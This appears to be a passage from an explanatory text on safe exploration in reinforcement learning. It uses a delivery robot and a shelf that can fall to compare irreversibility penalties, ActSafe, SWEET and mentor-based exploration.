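| 0 | No penalty is large enough |

When the model is certain that the shelf will fall, a penalty of less than a sixth of a delivery is enough for the agent to avoid it. But the predicted probability of the fall, p, is multiplied by the penalty, λ, so if either is zero, the other has no effect. λ is zero if nobody has thought about the shelf, and p is zero if the model is certain that the shelf will stay up. Exploring can make p more accurate, but it can't supply λ.

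The forecast also has to give the two routes different chances of a fall. If the model predicted the same chance of a fall at step 2 on both routes, the penalty would lower both values equally and the robot would still take the short one. A bonus that is still active also offsets some of the penalty. If the model is certain of the fall and the robot earns a bonus of 0.5 for seeing the fallen shelf, then until the bonus begins to fade, λ has to exceed 0.654 for the robot to avoid the fall.

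A designer who has thought of the shelf can solve the problem by setting λ to 10. It is harder to decide what to penalise when nobody has listed the side effects, and to learn to predict them accurately without causing too many.

### Learning which changes are hard to undo

One way to penalise side effects that nobody has listed is to penalise whatever is hard to reverse. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, trained a neural network to estimate this from experience. The network gives each state a number, h, which should tend to rise as time passes. The data come from an agent that acts at random. In one version, training maximises the average, over all recorded steps, of:

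change in h − c × (change in h)²

The constant c stops h from growing without limit. An agent that wanders between two rooms goes one way about as often as the other. An equal fall in h on the way back cancels any rise on the way out, and the squared term pushes the difference in h between the rooms towards zero. If a change only ever happens in one direction, no fall cancels the rise. With c at 0.5, the expression is largest when h rises by 1 each time that change occurs. States that arrive late and stay, such as a room full of broken vases, therefore get high values of h even though nobody has labelled them as bad.

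Rahaman and colleagues first tested this on a grid of 49 cells, about half of which held a vase. Entering a cell with a vase broke the vase but didn't affect the agent. This setup is very close to the shelf example. After training on 4,096 random walks, h stayed level while the agent moved about and jumped whenever it broke a vase. The jumps were similar in size, so the network had in effect learned to count broken vases.

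The team then added distractions. A patch of random pixels made the signal noisier, but the jumps remained visible. A patch that brightened steadily, like a clock, made h rise at every step, because the passing of time is a one-way change. The jumps were still mostly visible.

In Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, h rose sharply when the agent pushed a box against a wall. The method is uninformative in environments where no process runs in only one direction. For a simulated car in a valley, h was highest when the car was at rest at the bottom, where friction eventually brings it. Without friction, h was nearly the same everywhere.

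### One estimate and two rewards

Rahaman and colleagues proposed both a safety penalty and a curiosity reward based on h:

safe reward = task reward − β × (rise in h, or zero if h falls)

curiosity reward = −(change in h)

Both have a minus sign, so both discourage the robot from toppling the shelf. The curiosity reward also rewards the agent for lowering h, which means reaching states that random behaviour seldom reaches, such as the top of the hill for the car. A visit-count bonus would reward the robot for seeing a fallen shelf because the sight is rare, whereas the curiosity reward would penalise the fall because clumsy behaviour tends to cause it.

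With a plus sign, the same estimate would reward irreversible change, though Rahaman and colleagues neither propose nor test this. Suppose a fall raises h by 1 and the weight β is 0.2, so the change is worth 0.162 after discounting. With the minus sign, the robot in layout 1 goes around the shelf, because the 0.162 penalty is more than the 0.125 it would save on the short route. With the plus sign and the same knowledge of the shelf, the robot in layout 2 leaves the clear route to knock the shelf over, because the 0.162 bonus is more than the 0.125 it gives up. It would do so on every trip, because the rise in h doesn't shrink with familiarity as a novelty bonus does.

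Only the safety penalty was used in training an agent. The agent earned 1 for each step towards a goal and lost 1 for each step away from it. It also lost a little reward as time passed and a lot if time ran out. For the safety penalty, Rahaman and colleagues subtracted 4 whenever h jumped by more than a set amount. With this penalty, the agent broke fewer vases but also reached the goal less often. They hadn't made sure that it could always reach the goal without breaking a vase, and with vases in half the cells, it probably sometimes couldn't.

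The curiosity reward was tested only by comparing it with a reward an engineer might write. In a grid of tomato plants that dried out steadily, watering a plant lowered h by an amount that closely tracked the moisture the plant gained. A reward built from this signal largely matched the engineer's.

### Irreversible is not the same as harmful

The shelf shows a weakness in this approach, because a person stands it up between trips. If the recordings stop at the end of each trip, they contain only falls, and h rises by 1 for each. If they also cover the time between trips, they contain as many recoveries as falls, so h doesn't change and the penalty disappears, although the person still has to do the work. Rahaman and colleagues describe an extreme version of this problem. Someone who practises kintsugi, the Japanese art of mending broken pottery, could produce recordings in which time seems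 to run from broken vases to whole ones. They use a random agent partly because random actions are unlikely to mend anything.

The opposite error is to penalise changes that people want. Delivering a parcel is also a one-way change, and if it raises h by 1, the robot's reward for the delivery falls from 1 to 1 − β. In layout 1, the robot then goes around the shelf and still delivers parcels when β is between about 0.13 and 1. If β is above 1, it stops delivering.

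A random agent may also never reach the changes that matter, as Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge. An exploration bonus could help by bringing the agent to more of its environment, but the data would then reflect the explorer's habits. An agent that sought out unusual states might, like the pottery mender, make unlikely changes look normal.

### Exploring within a budget

Constrained exploration tries to protect the shelf while the robot is still learning, which a good estimate of harm doesn't do. It limits where a curious agent may explore. In *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), the agent has a task reward and a separate cost, such as 1 for each collision. A budget limits the agent's expected total cost in one episode.

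The agent starts with at least one policy already known to be safe. It learns a model from the resulting data, with a margin of error for each prediction. It then calculates the highest cost a policy could have under any model still consistent with the data. A policy counts as safe if this cost is within the budget. The agent runs the safe policy whose outcome is most uncertain, adds the results to its data, and repeats the process. After a set number of episodes, it stops exploring and pursues the task reward, still within the budget.

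Suppose a fall counts as 1 unit of harm, the limit on expected harm is 0.2, and five models estimate the chance of a fall at 0.05, 0.05, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. The average is 0.16, so a robot that used the average would touch the shelf. ActSafe uses the highest estimate, 0.5, which is over the limit, so its robot stays away. An ordinary curiosity bonus would reward the robot for touching the shelf because the models disagree about what would happen.

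The robot can still learn more about the shelf by approaching it gradually. In the theoretical version, a new policy counts as safe if the worst-case cost of a known policy, plus a measure of how much the two policies differ, fits the budget. With a budget of 0.2, if driving past at a distance has a worst-case cost of 0.15, only policies within 0.05 of it qualify. If more data lowers the worst case to 0.02, policies within 0.18 qualify. Curiosity is therefore useful for safety here, because reducing uncertainty about known policies allows more new ones to qualify.

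For neural networks, the team used an approximation. The agent has an ensemble of models, and the program adds a multiple of their disagreement to the predicted cost. During exploration, disagreement also serves as the reward, so it both attracts the agent and holds it back. The budget determines which effect is stronger.

### What the budget guarantees

A proof by As and colleagues shows that, under their assumptions and with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. After enough episodes, the agent also finds a policy close to the best one it can reach by extending its safe set.

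The guarantee concerns expected cost, so it doesn't rule out falls. With a budget of 0.2, the robot may follow a policy that topples the shelf on one trip in five. A budget of 0.01 still allows about 100 falls in 10,000 trips. If a single fall does permanent damage, the designer would need a budget near zero, and the robot might then never get close enough to the shelf to learn much about it.

The proof also assumes that small changes in state or action have only small effects. This is doubtful near a shelf, where a centimetre can separate a safe pass from a collision. The margins of error must also reflect how wrong the forecasts could be. If Young is right that the models in an ensemble can agree where they have no data, all five could forecast zero. The worst case would then be zero too, and the robot would treat the shelf as safe.

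Two further assumptions matter most for side effects. The agent knows the cost function from the start, so someone must already have included the shelf in it. The agent also needs safe policies to start from. As and colleagues call this second assumption crucial, since nobody can realistically ensure safety without prior knowledge of the system.

The first tests of ActSafe used a swinging pendulum and a pole hinged to a cart, with limits on how fast or how far these could move. ActSafe stayed within the limits throughout ten episodes of learning. A version without the pessimism broke them, as did an earlier method that explores without regard to safety. ActSafe's caution left it with a lower final reward.

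The next experiments used camera images and a point-shaped robot in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. ActSafe exceeded the safety limits much less often than three earlier methods, although one of those scored slightly higher. In three harder tasks, where no intermediate rewards guided the robot to its goal, ActSafe did far better than an agent that pursued only the task reward, and exceeded its safety limit only once. An exploration bonus and a safety constraint can therefore work together, at least when the designer has specified the harm.

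These networks started from random weights, which don't give a safe policy, so every agent got a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which unsafe behaviour was not penalised. The warm-up made up less than 5 percent of the data, and As and colleagues compare it to practice in a supervised setting. For the delivery robot, 200,000 steps would be 50,000 trips on the four-step route. If the robot made those trips near the real shelf, it might do most of the damage before the safe phase began.

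### Naming the harm after exploring

ActSafe requires a list of harms before it starts. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) partly relaxes this requirement by adding a budget to reward-free exploration. Jin and colleagues proved that enough reward-free exploration can prepare an agent for any reward chosen later.

SWEET requires a cost function, a budget, and a baseline policy whose expected cost is below the budget by a known margin. The agent runs the baseline until its model can predict the baseline's cost accurately enough. It then considers every policy whose estimated cost, plus the largest error the model could be making, fits the budget. It runs the one with the largest possible error, updates the model, and repeats until even that error is small.

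Once the agent has explored, a designer can give it any reward, along with a new cost and a new budget. Without exploring further, the agent finds a policy that stays within the new budget and earns nearly as much reward as the best such policy. Nobody has to name the shelf in advance, because the designer could notice it on the floor after the exploration phase, add a cost for falls, and have the robot plan with that cost from then on.

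But the original budget covers only the costs named at the start. If those were collisions with people, the robot could knock the shelf over throughout the exploration phase, and SWEET could help it avoid only later falls.

A cautious explorer can learn about policies too risky to run on every trip by mixing them with safer ones. Suppose the limit is 0.1 expected falls per trip and the clear route causes none. A robot with a 1 in 20 chance of taking the shelf route on each trip causes at most 0.05 falls per trip on average, yet over 1,000 trips it touches the shelf about 50 times. Huang and colleagues prove that once the model is accurate for all the mixtures within the limit, it must also be fairly accurate for the risky policies in them. "Zero constraint violation" therefore means that no trip's expected number of falls exceeds the limit, though shelves can still fall.

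The title's claim that safety requires almost no extra exploration also depends on treating the safety margins as constants. In the simpler of the paper's two settings, the upper limit on the number of episodes grows with one over the square of the gap between the budget and the lowest achievable cost. With a budget of 0.1 and a lowest cost of zero, that multiplies the limit by 100. A new constraint with the same gap can multiply it by another 100. The agent may need fewer episodes than the limit, but the gap can't be zero, so the theorem doesn't cover a budget that allows no falls.

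Huang and colleagues state that an agent with no information about its environment can't be sure of staying within its budget. They consider a safe baseline policy realistic because many engineering systems already run on policies that people have checked. A warehouse with human drivers or an older robot would have such a policy.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

After proving that some agents explore until something destroys or incapacitates them, Cohen and colleagues designed Mentee, an agent that explores only by letting a mentor act in its place. At each step, Mentee estimates how much it would learn about the environment and the mentor's habits if the mentor took over for periods of different lengths. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer. Otherwise, it takes the action it expects to earn the most reward.

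Cohen and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, Mentee's chance of deferring falls to zero and its expected reward eventually at least matches its mentor's. Mentee begins with only a finite amount to learn. If it always expected to gain more than some fixed amount of information by deferring, it would defer often enough to gain an infinite amount, which is impossible. Once it has little left to learn from the mentor, it can predict the results of the mentor's behaviour as well as its own, and will change its behaviour if its own is worse. The proof assumes that the mentor's actual policy is among those Mentee considers possible, and that Mentee gives little weight to the distant future.

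Mentee's test environment was a grid of 100 cells with walls, traps and dispensers that usually paid a reward of 1. An agent that fell into a trap received −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three agents that explored for themselves until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 percent of steps.

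The traps cut Mentee's own reward, so it had as much reason to avoid them as its mentor did, but driving through the shelf doesn't cut its reward. Suppose the mentor in layout 1 is a careful driver who always goes around the shelf, which is worth 0.531. The guarantee sets a minimum for Mentee's reward but no maximum. If Mentee works out that the short route takes four steps, it will expect 0.656 and drive through the shelf whenever it isn't deferring to the mentor. It learns from the mentor's behaviour but doesn't have to copy it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that Mentee could still destroy itself by generalising poorly while pursuing reward. In the shelf example, Mentee does harm even though it generalises correctly.

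They also describe an agent by Kosoy that takes an action in a given state only if it has seen the mentor take it there. That agent would never touch a shelf its mentor always avoided, even if nobody could explain why. However, it needs an environment with a finite number of states, all of which it can observe, and it can't discover a good route the mentor never tried.

The mentor could instead block dangerous actions as they come up. Cohen and colleagues think this would be better than Mentee if the mentor could recognise every such action, but they doubt that people can always do so in complex environments. A mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and then fail to see the danger when an agent begins to carry it out.

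### When the simulator leaves out the shelf

Simulation might remove the need for a mentor, since simulated falls do no damage and the designer can set the exploration bonus as high as they like. The ActSafe paper suggests using simulators to get the safe starting policies its method needs, but warns that real environments are complex and rarely match a simulator's assumptions exactly.

A small error in how the simulated shelf tips may not matter much, since the robot only has to predict that it will fall. A harm missing from the simulator is a bigger problem. Suppose the programmer made the shelf a fixed block. The curious robot bumps into it a thousand times and nothing happens. All five of its forecasts drop to zero, and the bonus fades as it should. Someone then remembers that real shelves can fall and adds a penalty for toppling them. The penalty has no effect on the robot's first real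 trip, because it is λ multiplied by a forecast of zero.

Using the most pessimistic of the five forecasts doesn't help either, because it is also zero. If the robot had never encountered a shelf, its forecasts might have differed, and ActSafe would then have kept it away. So in this case, exploring in a simulator is worse for the real shelf than having no experience of shelves.

Real experience can correct the error if the shelf is easy to stand up again. Suppose each fall moves the forecast a tenth of the way towards 1. With a penalty of 1, the robot in layout 1 starts going around after two falls, when the forecast reaches 0.19. With a penalty of 0.5, it takes four falls. If the shelf would break the first time it fell, a designer could widen the model's margins of error when the robot moves from the simulator to the warehouse. The robot would then be slower and more cautious at first,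 including around things that are fixed.

### What someone still has to supply

The methods ask for different kinds of help, so an overlooked shelf causes different problems for each.

| Method | What people supply | If nobody has thought of the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow-of-time penalty | A penalty weight, and random experience that includes falls | The penalty still applies, if the falls look irreversible |
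| ActSafe | A cost function, a budget and safe starting policies | The robot may topple it freely |
| SWEET | A cost function, a budget and a safe baseline with a margin | The robot may topple it while exploring, but a designer can add a cost afterwards |
| Mentee | A trusted mentor | The robot explores safely if the mentor avoids the shelf, but may topple it later for reward |
| Simulation | A simulator that includes the harm | The robot may learn that the shelf can't fall |

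The arrow of time comes closest to working without a list of harms, but it relies instead on a general rule about what is hard to undo, and people have to accept that rule's mistakes. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) keeps the two-phase design. The agent first looks for safe states from which one action leads to a state that could be safe but isn't yet certified. When the remaining uncertainty is low enough, it pursues reward only inside the region it has certified. This protects people from harms that the safety condition describes.

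A safe start can protect against harms that nobody has described, because it may include unwritten knowledge. A driver who goes around shelves out of habit protects them without a cost function. But ActSafe and SWEET allow the robot to leave the driver's route as soon as the named costs permit, and it then loses that protection. A robot that never left the route would keep the protection, but it would also never find the shorter, harmless routes that exploration is supposed to find.

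A designer could also use a language model to identify harms. Sancaktar and colleagues guided exploration by having GPT-4 choose the more interesting of two images. A designer could ask such a model which of two images the warehouse's owner would prefer, and turn its answers into a penalty. This could give λ a value for shelves, spilled boxes and other things nobody had listed, if the damage showed in the image and the model judged the owner's wishes correctly. None of the works described here tests this. To prevent the first fall, the robot's world model would also have to predict the fallen shelf well enough to produce an image of it, and the language model would have to judge that image before the shelf fell.
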